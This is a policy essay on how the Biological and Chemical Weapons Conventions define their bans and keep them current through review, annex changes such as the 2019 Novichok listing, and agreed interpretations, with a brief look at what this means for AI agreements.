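# How the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions review science and technology, and whether AI agreements can copy them

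## The two treaties and how they define what they ban

Nearly every country has renounced biological and chemical weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened in 1993. Biology and chemistry have changed a great deal since then, and each treaty requires its members to consider these changes when they meet to review how it is working. The CWC has a permanent organisation with a standing board of scientific advisers, while the BWC has a review conference every five years, and diplomats in Geneva are still negotiating a scientific mechanism for it.

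An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would have the same problem, because its subject would keep changing after governments signed. The two conventions are among the few places where governments have dealt with this problem for decades. How much of their practice is worth copying depends first on how the bans are worded. A ban on named items needs constant updating, but a broader ban may need very little, so it can seem that a broader ban needs no scientific review at all.

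### Members and machinery

The BWC is the older and less detailed of the two treaties. It entered into force on 26 March 1975 and has 15 articles. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts 189 states parties (the countries bound by a treaty) on its introductory page, *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The BWC covers the stages before use, forbidding states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep such weapons.

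The Biological Weapons Convention created no organisation to check that its member states comply. Its Implementation Support Unit, set up just after the treaty's 2006 conference, is a small office in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and has no inspectors. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the unit gives administrative support to meetings, helps with implementing the treaty and widening its membership, and handles "confidence-building measures", which are reports that states exchange about their own relevant activities.

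In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who reports from BWC meetings, gives the treaty a major part of the credit for biological weapons not spreading over the past half-century in the way many commentators feared. He acknowledges that it lacks an institutional structure and formal verification, which is why people often call it weak. States began negotiating a legally binding protocol to the treaty in the 1990s, but the talks halted in 2001.

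The CWC entered into force on 29 April 1997 and set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which now has 193 member states. Alexander Kelle, in *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), a journal issue from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), called the treaty the first multilateral agreement to ban a class of weapons of mass destruction, provide for verifying their elimination and create a body to oversee both. Within about five years of its entry into force, four states had declared stocks of chemical weapons at 33 locations, eleven had declared 61 past or present production facilities, and OPCW staff had carried out many routine inspections.

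Both treaties provide for a review conference about every five years, at which states parties examine how the treaty is working. BWC review conferences decide by consensus, so any single state party can block agreement. According to Guthrie, delegations rarely get all they want but will agree as long as each thinks the gains outweigh the losses. The 2022 review conference did not reach consensus on the article-by-article review, in which states normally write down how they interpret the ban. Its president announced on the last day that this review had been dropped from the final document, as CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) records.

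### A ban by purpose

Article I of the BWC covers biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin, if their types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does.) It does not list specific diseases. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine. If it keeps far more than any vaccine work could justify, the state is in breach, even if no one ever makes a weapon from it.

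The CWC arrives at the same place by a different grammar. In the text of Article II that OPCW publishes, every toxic chemical and every precursor (a chemical reactant used in making one) is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is anything that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. The article then names the permitted purposes:

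- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on using toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not define a "chemical weapons purpose". The treaty lists what states may do and bans everything else.

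Lawyers and diplomats call this kind of definition the general purpose criterion. It bans agents or chemicals by the purpose for which someone holds them, so it covers new ones without naming them. The idea is older than either treaty. According to The Trench, the website of the arms control scholar Jean Pascal Zanders, it first appeared in full in the draft treaty considered at the disarmament conference of 1932–34, after several years of technical committee meetings at the League of Nations.

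Chlorine is the usual example, and Zanders uses it in The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, written while OPCW investigators were looking into an attack on the Syrian town of Douma. The chlorine a waterworks keeps to disinfect water is an ordinary industrial chemical, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if someone releases it to hurt people.

Both articles add the clause on types and quantities because anyone can claim a good purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's National Authority CWC, the office that implements the treaty there, describes the wording as an element of intent combined with an objective element, which is meant to prevent abuse of the intent element. Intentions are hard to prove, but quantities can be measured, and a waterworks with fifty years' supply of chlorine would have trouble justifying it as stock for treating water.

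The CWC lists law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The BWC does not mention it, so a police force that wanted to use a toxin would have to argue that policing is a "peaceful purpose".

### What the schedules are for

The CWC's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. Under Article II, they identify chemicals chosen "for the application of verification measures" rather than define chemical weapons. They determine what a state must declare and what the OPCW may inspect. They also govern trade. States parties may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, as Kelle explains in UNIDIR's issue. With these countries, they could trade Schedule 2 chemicals only during the first three years after the treaty entered into force, and they need end-use certificates to trade Schedule 3 chemicals.

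The Chemical Weapons Convention bans some uses of chemicals that are not on its schedules and allows some uses of chemicals that are. Chlorine is on no schedule, but it is a chemical weapon when someone uses it as one. Saxitoxin, a natural poison, is on Schedule 1, the strictest, but a research laboratory may lawfully hold a small amount.

States decide whether a chemical belongs on Schedule 1 by judging its risk. Under the guidelines reproduced in OPCW (2019), they consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, and whether it otherwise poses a high risk because of its potential for such use. An estimate of that potential can be out of date within a few years, and the purpose test will not correct it.

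Inspection extends somewhat beyond the listed chemicals. The verification rules also cover some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes equipment for making any chemical, listed or not, that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned.

The BWC has no schedules and no inspections. Its closest equivalent is the exchange of confidence-building measures. The 2006 review conference noted that only a limited number of states parties submitted a report each year, in text reprinted in the BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011).

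### Four ways science can weaken a definition

People who say that science is "outpacing" a treaty can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly. Four are worth keeping apart.

1. A gap: something new does the kind of harm the negotiators had in mind, and the words of the ban do not reach it. The remedy is new words.
2. An ambiguity: the words may reach it or may not, because a term that was clear at the time of drafting has lost its edges. States need to agree on a reading.
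3. A blind spot: the ban plainly covers the thing, but declarations and inspections no longer catch it. This was the position of the Novichok nerve agents, which were illegal as weapons all along and stood on no schedule until states parties added some of them. Here the lists and the inspectors' methods have to change, and the ban can stay as it is.
4. A loophole: the treaty permits some activity, such as defensive research or policing, and new science makes that activity better cover for a weapons programme, or turns the permitted thing into something close to a weapon. The remedy is a narrower exemption, or more openness from those who rely on it.

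A purpose-based definition protects very well against gaps but much less against the other three. It also makes loopholes more important, because what is banned then depends on which purposes are allowed.

### Toxins and bioregulators

Toxins are poisons that living organisms make. Bioregulators, such as hormones and the signalling molecules of the nervous system, are substances a body makes to control its processes. Some of them can incapacitate or kill in the wrong amount. A course from the EU's non-proliferation consortium, EUNPDC eLearning, places both toxins and bioregulators between biological and chemical weapons. They come from living things, as germs do, but do not reproduce.

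Both treaties cover toxins. The OPCW counts a toxin used in violation of the treaties as both a chemical and a biological weapon, whether an organism or a laboratory produced it. The Biological Weapons Convention's 2006 review conference declared the scope of Article I "comprehensive", covering natural, artificial and altered agents and toxins, and their components, whether they affect humans, animals or plants.

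*Lost in the Gap* (Crowley and Dando, 2023) describes a growing ability to synthesise bioregulators and modify them chemically in ways that make them behave quite differently in the body. Because the BWC does not define "toxin", it is unclear how far such a molecule can depart from the natural one before the treaty's ban on toxins no longer covers it. The question hardly arises under the CWC, because any chemical that can incapacitate through its action on life processes is a toxic chemical, whether or not it was based on a natural molecule.

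The blind spot is larger, because the schedules name just two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, and the BWC has no inspectors to look for the rest. Julian Perry Robinson, a long-time scholar of both treaties whom Crowley and Dando quote, observed that the overlap between the treaties gave the people who run each one an excuse to leave toxins to the people who run the other. Crowley and Dando speak of a "regulatory gap", but in the terms used above it is chiefly a blind spot, since both treaties cover toxins and hardly anyone is checking.

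Syria's case shows that even a listed toxin can escape verification. When Syria joined the CWC in 2013, its first declaration gave inadequate information about its toxin work. The OPCW's Director-General set up a team in April 2014 to resolve doubts about the declaration, and Syria later declared a facility for making ricin. It said it had disposed of all the ricin before the treaty bound it, which left no stock for inspectors to verify. It also said the ricin had been for medical purposes, yet it declared the site as a chemical weapons production facility, a category that excludes the small facility a state may keep for permitted work. The OPCW reported in 2018 that it had verified the destruction of all the declared production facilities. Crowley and Dando still regard the ricin facility's purpose as an open question, which seems reasonable. A state that made an unlisted toxin and claimed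 a medical reason would have had much less to declare.

Crowley and Dando report most on the loopholes, and their evidence there needs the most care. They cite a 2018 paper by scientists from India's defence research organisation and related bodies, which argued that the BWC's ban on most pathogens made it necessary to search native plants for new "bio-threat agents" for self-defence. If the scientists meant weapons, that reading is plainly wrong, because "protective" in Article I means protection against such agents, and a state that keeps one as a deterrent is keeping a weapon. Even so, people with a professional interest in the subject put the argument in print. Crowley and Dando also recount a long dispute over whether the United States reads the BWC as allowing it to develop biological weapons for "threat assessment". They add that the United States has published enough to show a medical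 or protective purpose for much of the work in question and is far more open than many countries, but that outsiders still cannot judge all of it. They also report whistleblowers' allegations about Soviet bioregulator research in the 1980s, and state that no evidence has emerged of anyone developing or using a bioregulator weapon there. The concern is about research that could be turned to such a use.

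Law enforcement is the other exemption under strain. Pepper spray contains a substance of biological origin, and the CWC lets police use it in suitable types and quantities but forbids it as a method of warfare. Whether the general purpose criterion covers riot control agents at all has been disputed for decades. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, argued from the treaty's text that it does, because every riot control agent also meets the definition of a toxic chemical. Meselson and Perry Robinson (2003), in *Towards the Sixth BWC Review Conference and Beyond*, considered the wish for special exemptions for "non-lethal" weapons among the most serious dangers to both treaties. They complained that only New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland had raised the issue in their national statements at the first CWC review conference.

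Technology has since widened what the exemption allows. In February 2023 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of 25 experts who serve in a personal capacity, warned that devices for spreading riot control agents over wide areas increasingly resemble military equipment and could be filled with other substances. Even when the chemical is legal and the user is a police officer, someone could now turn such a system to another use more quickly than before, and the definition does not account for that.

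### Sequence data and design software

Digital sequence data records the order of the units in a piece of DNA, RNA or protein. Design software proposes new molecules or routes for making them. Neither is an agent, a toxin or a chemical, so the purpose test is much harder to apply to them.

The treaties' bans on objects leave a gap for software. Article I of the BWC covers agents and toxins, together with weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them, and a computer file is none of these. A design program does not fit the term "equipment" because the BWC's wording covers only equipment designed to use an agent, and the program is used long before there is an agent to use. The CWC is narrower, covering only equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with munitions and devices. The 2006 conference affirmed that Article I applies to all relevant developments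 in the life sciences and other fields. This means that no technique for making an agent is exempt, but the technique itself still does not count as an agent.

However, the treaties ban conduct as well as objects, which narrows the gap a good deal. States parties to the BWC promise never to "develop" biological weapons, and a government that used software to design an agent for hostile purposes would be developing one on any natural reading, even if it had not yet made any. Under Article III, in UNODA's summary, they also undertake not to assist, encourage or induce anyone in any way to acquire such weapons. Handing a design to a country known to want a weapon would surely count. It is less clear whether publishing a general-purpose model that a stranger later misuses would count, because the provision is ambiguous about how much the helper has to know.

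The BWC's provisions on information mostly protect its exchange. Article X, in the treaty text that NTI reproduces, gives states parties a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information for peaceful purposes. Under Article III, the 2006 conference called for export controls that authorise a transfer only when the intended use is permitted. It also repeated that states should not use the article to restrict transfers of scientific knowledge for purposes consistent with the treaty. Governments could therefore cite the conference's statements either to limit the circulation of a dangerous dataset or to seek access to it.

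According to CBW Events, the chair of the BWC Working Group, which has been negotiating measures to strengthen the treaty, pointed in August 2026 to recent reports of people using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Once someone builds such a virus, it is a biological agent like any other and Article I applies to it in full, but the design itself is not an agent.

For the CWC, the more pressing problem is detecting violations. Inspectors look for plants, stocks and shipments. A temporary working group of the Scientific Advisory Board (a panel set up to study one question) concluded in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that software and remotely operated laboratories could alter the traditional signs of weapons-related activity. The group also noted that future chemicals of concern might not appear in the existing schedules. Prohibited weapons would still be illegal,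 but violations could become harder to detect.

The clause that checks a claimed purpose against type and quantity is also weaker when applied to information. The amount of a toxin in a laboratory is evidence of what the laboratory is for. The number of copies of a file is not, because one copy is as useful as a thousand. The file's type may tell an inspector just as little, since a drug company needs a program that predicts toxicity to avoid poisoning patients, and someone who wanted to poison people would need the same program. If neither type nor quantity helps, only intent is left, and the negotiators added this objective element because they did not want to rely on intent.

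### Whether a purpose-based ban needs a science review

For everything that is an agent or a chemical, the general purpose criterion works so well that one can fairly ask what a science review would add. Step by step, the argument against having one goes like this:

1. Each treaty bans any biological agent, toxin or toxic chemical that someone holds for a purpose the treaty does not permit.
2. A discovery can produce new agents, or new ways of making old ones. It cannot turn a hostile purpose into a permitted one.
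3. Therefore no discovery can carry an agent outside the ban.
4. The point of reviewing science is to keep the ban up to date.
5. A ban that no discovery can put out of date does not need the review.

The first three steps are close to correct. In *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) accept that the BWC's intent-based definition keeps it comprehensive despite developments that nobody could have anticipated around 1970. The exception is information, where there may be no agent for the ban to apply to.

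The fourth step is the weak one. There were always reasons to review the science besides keeping the treaties' wording up to date. The negotiators evidently thought so too, since they included a duty to consider scientific developments in the same treaties as the purpose test.

States still have to agree how the test applies. Whether a quantity has a peaceful justification depends on facts that change. The amount of a pathogen that a vaccine project plausibly needs, for example, depends on current production methods. Whether a modified hormone is a toxin, or a riot control device has become a weapon system, depends on what it can now do. If states do not work out answers together, each will decide alone, and they may disagree, as they did over "threat assessment".

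They must also decide what to monitor. This is a very strong argument for reviewing science under the CWC, because its schedules are lists, which go out of date whatever the treaty's definition says. The argument is weaker for the BWC, which has no list of agents to revise and no inspectorate to redirect, so a review can inform only national law, export controls and voluntary reports. Revill and colleagues argue that review is still worthwhile, because science can undermine export controls or change how useful a biological weapon looks to a government without changing the scope of the ban. It can also improve the detection of outbreaks. By their count, authors in 31 countries published academic articles on biotechnology in 1990, compared with 113 countries in 2018, so people in many more places now have to judge the purpose of such work.

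Perhaps very few governments hold the argument from the definition. Revill and colleagues surveyed the BWC's then 183 states parties, and 42 replied. Of these, 39 called a science review mechanism "essential" or "important", and 38 of the 41 who answered a further question thought it important or essential that such a mechanism address compliance. The respondents were self-selected, and Revill and colleagues warn that the sample is not statistically representative. The doubters objected that a mechanism was not justified in the "absence of a verification mechanism", or that an institution for international cooperation under Article X should come first. None of their reported reasons concerned the breadth of Article I.

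The objection about verification is harder to answer than the argument from the definition. Governments can use a review under the BWC to identify developments that should worry them and decide what to put on their export control lists. But the treaty provides no inspectors to send if they conclude that a particular kind of laboratory needs closer scrutiny.

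## Three legal ways to keep a definition current

When a scientific review finds something important, governments still need a legal way to act on it. They can amend the treaty. Under the CWC, they can also change the technical annexes through a shorter process called the simplified change procedure. Or they can agree on how to interpret the existing text.

Only an amendment can extend the ban to something it doesn't cover. The simplified procedure can add a missing chemical to the schedules, and an agreed reading can settle an ambiguity. The CWC's members used the simplified procedure to list the Novichok nerve agents in 2019. In 2021 they tried to agree on the meaning of a disputed term about policing, but had to vote on it.

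### Amending the treaty

Any state party to the CWC may propose an amendment. Under Article XV, the OPCW's Director-General circulates the text, and a special Amendment Conference meets only if at least a third of the states parties (65 of the present 193) tell him within 30 days that they support considering it further. The conference adopts the amendment if a majority of all states parties (at least 97), not just those attending, vote for it and none votes against.

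The amendment enters into force 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified or accepted it. It then binds all states parties, including those that abstained or stayed away. Each yes vote therefore brings the amendment closer to a majority but also adds a government that must ratify it before it takes effect. A government that disliked an amendment but did not want to be seen opposing it could block it by voting yes and never ratifying.

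The BWC's amendment clause, Article XI, is two sentences long. Any state party may propose an amendment, which enters into force once a majority of states parties (95 of 189) have accepted it, so no single government can veto it. The amendment binds only the states that have accepted it, and others can accept it later. The article sets no deadlines and requires no special conference.

That is a serious drawback for a definition. If half the members accepted a wider ban and half did not, the same laboratory work could violate the treaty in one member state and be lawful in another. The CWC's rule avoids this, but it lets any state block an amendment by voting against it.

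The CWC's definition of a chemical weapon is in Article II, so only an amendment can change it. The schedules are in an annex, which is much easier to change. This arrangement seems sensible because the definition already covers every toxic chemical, so governments will seldom need to widen it. A conference that reopened the definition might just as easily narrow it.

### Changing the schedules

The simplified change procedure applies only to the CWC's annexes, and only to changes of "an administrative or technical nature". Every change to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the schedules, must use this procedure. The negotiators excluded a few sensitive provisions, including the rules for challenge inspections, which one state can demand on another's territory. The BWC has no annexes that such a procedure could change.

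Under paragraph 5 of Article XV, the steps are as follows.

1. A state party sends the proposed text to the Director-General with the information needed to judge it. Other states parties may add information. The Director-General promptly passes all of it to every state party, to the Executive Council (the 41 governments that oversee the OPCW between its annual conferences) and to the UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary.
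2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates what it would mean for the treaty and its implementation, and circulates the evaluation.
3. Within 90 days of receipt, the Council examines the proposal, including whether it really is administrative or technical, and sends all states parties a recommendation with its reasons. They have 10 days to acknowledge it.
4. States parties then have 90 days to object. If the Council recommended adoption and nobody objects, the change goes through. If the Council recommended rejection and nobody objects, the proposal fails.
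5. If anyone does object, the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, decides at its next session "as a matter of substance".
6. The Director-General notifies everyone of the result, and an approved change enters into force for all states parties 180 days later, unless the Council recommends or the Conference decides on a different period.

A proposal that used every day allowed and met no objection would therefore take 360 days, plus however long the Director-General needed to send the notification.

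When a change is decided "as a matter of substance", the OPCW's members seek consensus first but may vote if they cannot reach it. A vote in the Council requires two thirds of all its members, which is 28 votes, and a vote in the Conference requires two thirds of those present and voting. One government can therefore delay a change by some months but cannot block it, whereas it could block one under the BWC's consensus rule.

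A government that loses the vote is still bound by the result. When the Conference used the procedure in November 2019, the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed that states parties did not have to ratify or accept the changes. States rarely agree in advance to be bound by rules they may have voted against. They can accept this more easily for the schedules, because changing the schedules does not change the ban itself.

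### Novichok before 2018

Until 2018 nobody had tried the procedure on the schedules, although Novichoks, a new class of nerve agents that a former Soviet scientist had written about, were an obvious candidate. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered them in 2011. In the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2013), the board's chair, Stefan Mogl, told states parties that the board had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of these agents. The board made no specific recommendation to change the schedules, and pointed out that the treaty's definition would cover any chemical someone might use as a weapon.

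That was legally correct, but it did not help inspectors, who mostly look for listed chemicals. The board knew this, and the same report advised the OPCW to prepare for evidence of a chemical attack in which no scheduled chemical could be found, a situation its laboratories faced five years later.

It is debatable how far the board's ignorance was a scientific problem. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) gives the fullest account of the listing. Kelle, who was a policy officer at the OPCW at the time, reports that the published descriptions contradicted one another and that no information was available to confirm them in 2011 or early 2018. But the people who could have confirmed them would have been in a government weapons programme, if there was one. In March 2018 Britain accused Russia of having failed for many years to declare chemical weapons programmes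 dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected the accusations as unfounded. If Britain was right, the board lacked information because a government had withheld it, and reading more of the published literature would not have helped.

### From Salisbury to a proposal

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance, and an OPCW team took its own samples. Several independent laboratories found the same chemical Britain had reported, and the OPCW issued a summary on 12 April. The chemical was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. On 30 June a second exposure to the chemical in Amesbury led to a death.

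Governments soon called for it to be listed. Guatemala asked on 4 April whether the incident might lead states to use Article XV. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft changes to the schedules. But only a state party can start the procedure, which according to Kelle the governments making these calls did not fully appreciate. On 2 May the Director-General asked states parties for information on new types of nerve agent, and he asked the board for advice. On 3 July the board recommended that states consider whether the schedules needed changing. No state filed a proposal for another three and a half months.

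On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. At the end of November, Russia submitted a rival proposal with five groups. CBW Events' *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) notes that both proposals included the Salisbury chemical. By this stage, then, no one was publicly arguing that it should stay off the list. OPCW's *Opening Remarks of the Director-General* (2019) described the two proposals as the first requests to change the schedules since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

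2018 was a bad year to start because the OPCW's members were divided over whether the organisation should say who was responsible for chemical attacks. In June they voted to let it do so, over strong opposition. The review conference that November ended without an agreed final report, mainly because of this dispute.

### The objections

The Council considered the joint proposal on 14 January 2019. According to OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019), the Council agreed by consensus to recommend adoption, and Russia "disassociated itself", which put its disagreement on record without blocking the decision.

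Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, explained why in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (2019). In May 2018 Russia had supplied more than 300 pages on several hundred compounds from the scientific literature, and he complained that this material had been "left hanging". He thought the joint proposal was far too narrow. He also thought it was politically motivated, because its sponsors had tied it to Britain's account of the Salisbury attack. Russia had asked the Council to consider the two proposals together, but the Council refused on what he called formalities.

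He also objected on scientific grounds. The proposal gave an example chemical for each family, and he said the sponsors could cite no literature on these chemicals, which might not exist or might not be toxic. The guidelines for Schedule 1 require states to consider whether a chemical is toxic enough to be used as a weapon, and he argued, in effect, that nobody could judge this for a chemical that had never been made.

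His question is reasonable, but it proves less than he wanted. Since 1993 the schedules had listed some chemicals by family, which covers every possible member of the family, whether or not anyone has produced it. A list limited to chemicals that someone has made and published would always be easy to evade. This complaint also conflicts somewhat with his other one, that the proposal covered too little.

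Russia's own proposal came before the Council on 25 February. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, had concluded that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The European Union backed the other four in a statement (OPCW, 2019), and Stewart (2019) told the Council that British experts had reached very similar conclusions to the Secretariat's. But Russia had submitted all five groups as a package, which the Council voted down.

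This exposed a gap in the procedure. Article XV covers cases where the Council recommends adoption or rejection, but a failed vote to adopt is not clearly either. The Conference did not settle the point when it made its decision. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records only that a state party had objected to the "contents" of the note reporting the outcome of the Council's meeting.

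Russia objected to the joint proposal on 9 April 2019, shortly before the period for objections ended. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. A few days later, the Russian foreign ministry called the joint proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*. Because of these objections, both proposals had to go to the Conference, which was not due to meet until late November.

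### The decision of November 2019

During the wait, Russia and the three sponsors of the joint proposal held consultations over the summer, with the Secretariat taking part. On 24 September, Russia submitted a modified text that took account of the Secretariat's criticisms. The United States said it could join a consensus on both proposals, in a statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Strengthening the CWC and Raising the Cost of Non-Compliance*.

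On 27 November the Conference adopted both by consensus. According to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), this took a few seconds. No delegation asked to speak, and the chair gavelled both decisions through together. The Director-General notified states parties on 10 December, and the changes took effect 180 days later, on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The new entries do not use the word "Novichok".

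From the poisoning to the entry into force took 826 days:

| Stage | Dates | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning to laboratory results | 4 March – 12 April 2018 | 39 | Science |
| Results to the Director-General's request for information | 12 April – 2 May 2018 | 20 | Politics |
| Request to the board's advice | 2 May – 3 July 2018 | 62 | Science |
| Advice to the joint proposal | 3 July – 16 October 2018 | 105 | Politics |
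| Proposal to the Director-General's evaluation | 16 October – 14 December 2018 | 59 | Science |
| Evaluation to the Council's recommendation | 14 December 2018 – 14 January 2019 | 31 | Treaty procedure |
| Recommendation to Russia's objection | 14 January – 9 April 2019 | 85 | Treaty procedure |
| Objection to the Conference's decision | 9 April – 27 November 2019 | 232 | Politics |
| Decision to notification | 27 November – 10 December 2019 | 13 | Treaty procedure |
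| Notification to entry into force | 10 December 2019 – 7 June 2020 | 180 | Treaty procedure |

On this count, scientific work took 160 days, about a fifth of the total. Fixed procedure took 309 days and politics took 357. This division is approximate. Some of the 232 days went to revising Russia's fifth group, which was partly scientific work, and much of the rest went to waiting for an annual meeting. Chemists as well as diplomats may have spent part of the 105 days before the joint proposal drafting it. The scientists still met every deadline they had. The Director-General's evaluation of the joint proposal took 59 of the 60 days allowed, and his evaluation of the Russian proposal took all 60.

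Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal would have been approved in mid-April 2019 and entered into force around 11 October, about eight months earlier than it did. The Conference adopted the same two families that the Council had recommended in January, so the delay did not improve that proposal. The delay did matter a good deal for the Russian chemicals, because Burundi's objection kept them under consideration and, over the following months, a package that had lost a vote became one that everyone could accept.

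The sponsors needed only two thirds of the vote in November, so they could probably have won without Russia. They reached consensus instead, which was better because a state that had joined it would find it hard to call the new entries illegitimate later. Kelle calls the agreement a "temporary island of cooperation" at an organisation otherwise deadlocked over compliance.

In principle, the new entries bound every state party on the same day, and Article XV makes no provision for separate national dates. But the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date they came into force for Canada, one of the three original sponsors. That is eight months after the treaty's date. The gap may reflect domestic formalities, but it suggests that a change can bind all states before every government's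 own law is ready.

The states parties had spent more than two years closing a gap in the schedules, and the updated list was out of date within three months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Germany asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW's analysis found a nerve agent that was closely related to the newly listed ones but was not on any schedule. The purpose-based ban covered it, as it had covered the Salisbury chemical in 2018. Kelle concluded that lists will always be a limited way of putting a general ban into practice, and he recommended that states parties reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference.

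### Agreeing on what the words mean

The remaining way is for the parties to agree on how to interpret the text, without changing it. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), anyone interpreting a treaty starts from the ordinary meaning of its words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Under Article 31(3), the interpreter must also take into account, together with the context, any subsequent agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how to apply it and any subsequent practice that shows such an agreement, among other things.

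So the interpreter has to take an agreed reading into account but need not treat it as conclusive. It ranks well above the negotiating record, which Article 32 treats as a supplementary aid. Any state party can propose an agreed reading, and it needs no signature or ratification. But the agreement must be "between the parties", which means all of them. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, the International Court of Justice declined to treat certain resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as subsequent agreements because some parties, notably Japan, had not supported them.

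The BWC relies almost entirely on this route. Its review conferences have recorded "additional understandings", interpretations of particular articles agreed by consensus. That consensus makes them good candidates for subsequent agreements under Article 31(3). Some states parties do not attend these conferences, and their silence is arguably weak evidence of consent. Few governments would want to make this argument publicly, because it would cast doubt on every earlier understanding, including those they support.

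An interpretation must also fit the treaty's existing words. States could agree that "toxin" includes a modified version of a natural molecule, since the treaty does not define the term, but agreeing that it includes a computer file would in effect amend the treaty without ratification.

That legal weight requires consensus. Under the BWC, any government can block an agreed interpretation by refusing to join the consensus. The CWC's members can vote on an interpretation instead.

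### The 2021 vote on chemicals for policing

Chemicals that act on the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) can impair perception or make a person unconscious. Law enforcement is one of the purposes the CWC permits, but the treaty does not define the term. CBW Events lists it among the ambiguities that negotiators deliberately left in the treaty because they could not otherwise agree on the whole text. Some governments read the term as allowing police to spray a sedative into a building to end a siege. Russian security forces did something similar at a Moscow theatre in 2002, and more than a hundred hostages died.

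In 2003 the Scientific Advisory Board thought it unlikely that anyone would find a compound of this kind with a sufficient margin between the incapacitating dose and the lethal dose. In 2008 it warned that drug research was finding many new compounds that act very selectively on the nervous system, some of which people could legitimately develop for policing. In a 2013 summary, Mogl was firmer about the risks, calling the term "non-lethal" inappropriate for such chemicals because toxicity depends on dose. Responses vary with age, sex and health, and an agent released in the field spreads unevenly, so nobody can predict the dose that any one person will get.

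The advice bears directly on the treaty's requirement that the types and quantities of chemicals suit the purpose, though it doesn't settle what "law enforcement" means. If the police cannot control the dose, it is hard to see what quantity would be suitable for subduing people without killing them. The advice also helps explain why the proposal concentrated on aerosols, since a doctor who injects one patient can control the dose.

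The name of the category changed too. Diplomats had talked about "incapacitants" until 2014, when Australia suggested that the term was holding back the debate and introduced "central nervous system-acting chemicals". Australia, Switzerland and the United States then led the work on a draft. On 11 March 2021, the Executive Council approved a decision titled *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (OPCW, 2021). The Conference of the States Parties adopted a decision with the same title on 1 December, sponsored by 52 governments according to OPCW (2021).

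The vote was 85 to 10, according to a US government report that Iran Watch reproduces. Under the decision, as the report summarises it, states parties understand aerosolised use of these chemicals to be inconsistent with law enforcement as a "purpose not prohibited" under the treaty. The report also says the United States pursued the decision partly because it was worried that Iran and Russia were developing such chemicals for offensive purposes.

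Two days later, Shulgin told TASS that Russia opposed the decision because it ran counter to the treaty and did not specify which chemicals it was meant to ban. "There are about 10,000 such substances", he said, and people use them in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other fields.

The complaint about unnamed chemicals is the weaker of the two. The general purpose criterion names no chemicals either, and in the text the OPCW published, the Conference began its decision by stressing that the treaty's prohibitions are not limited to listed chemicals. The decision concerns what police may release into the air, so it does not threaten farmers or drug companies. A police force might reasonably want to know whether a particular product counts as acting on the central nervous system, but a list would bring back the problem that the Navalny case exposed.

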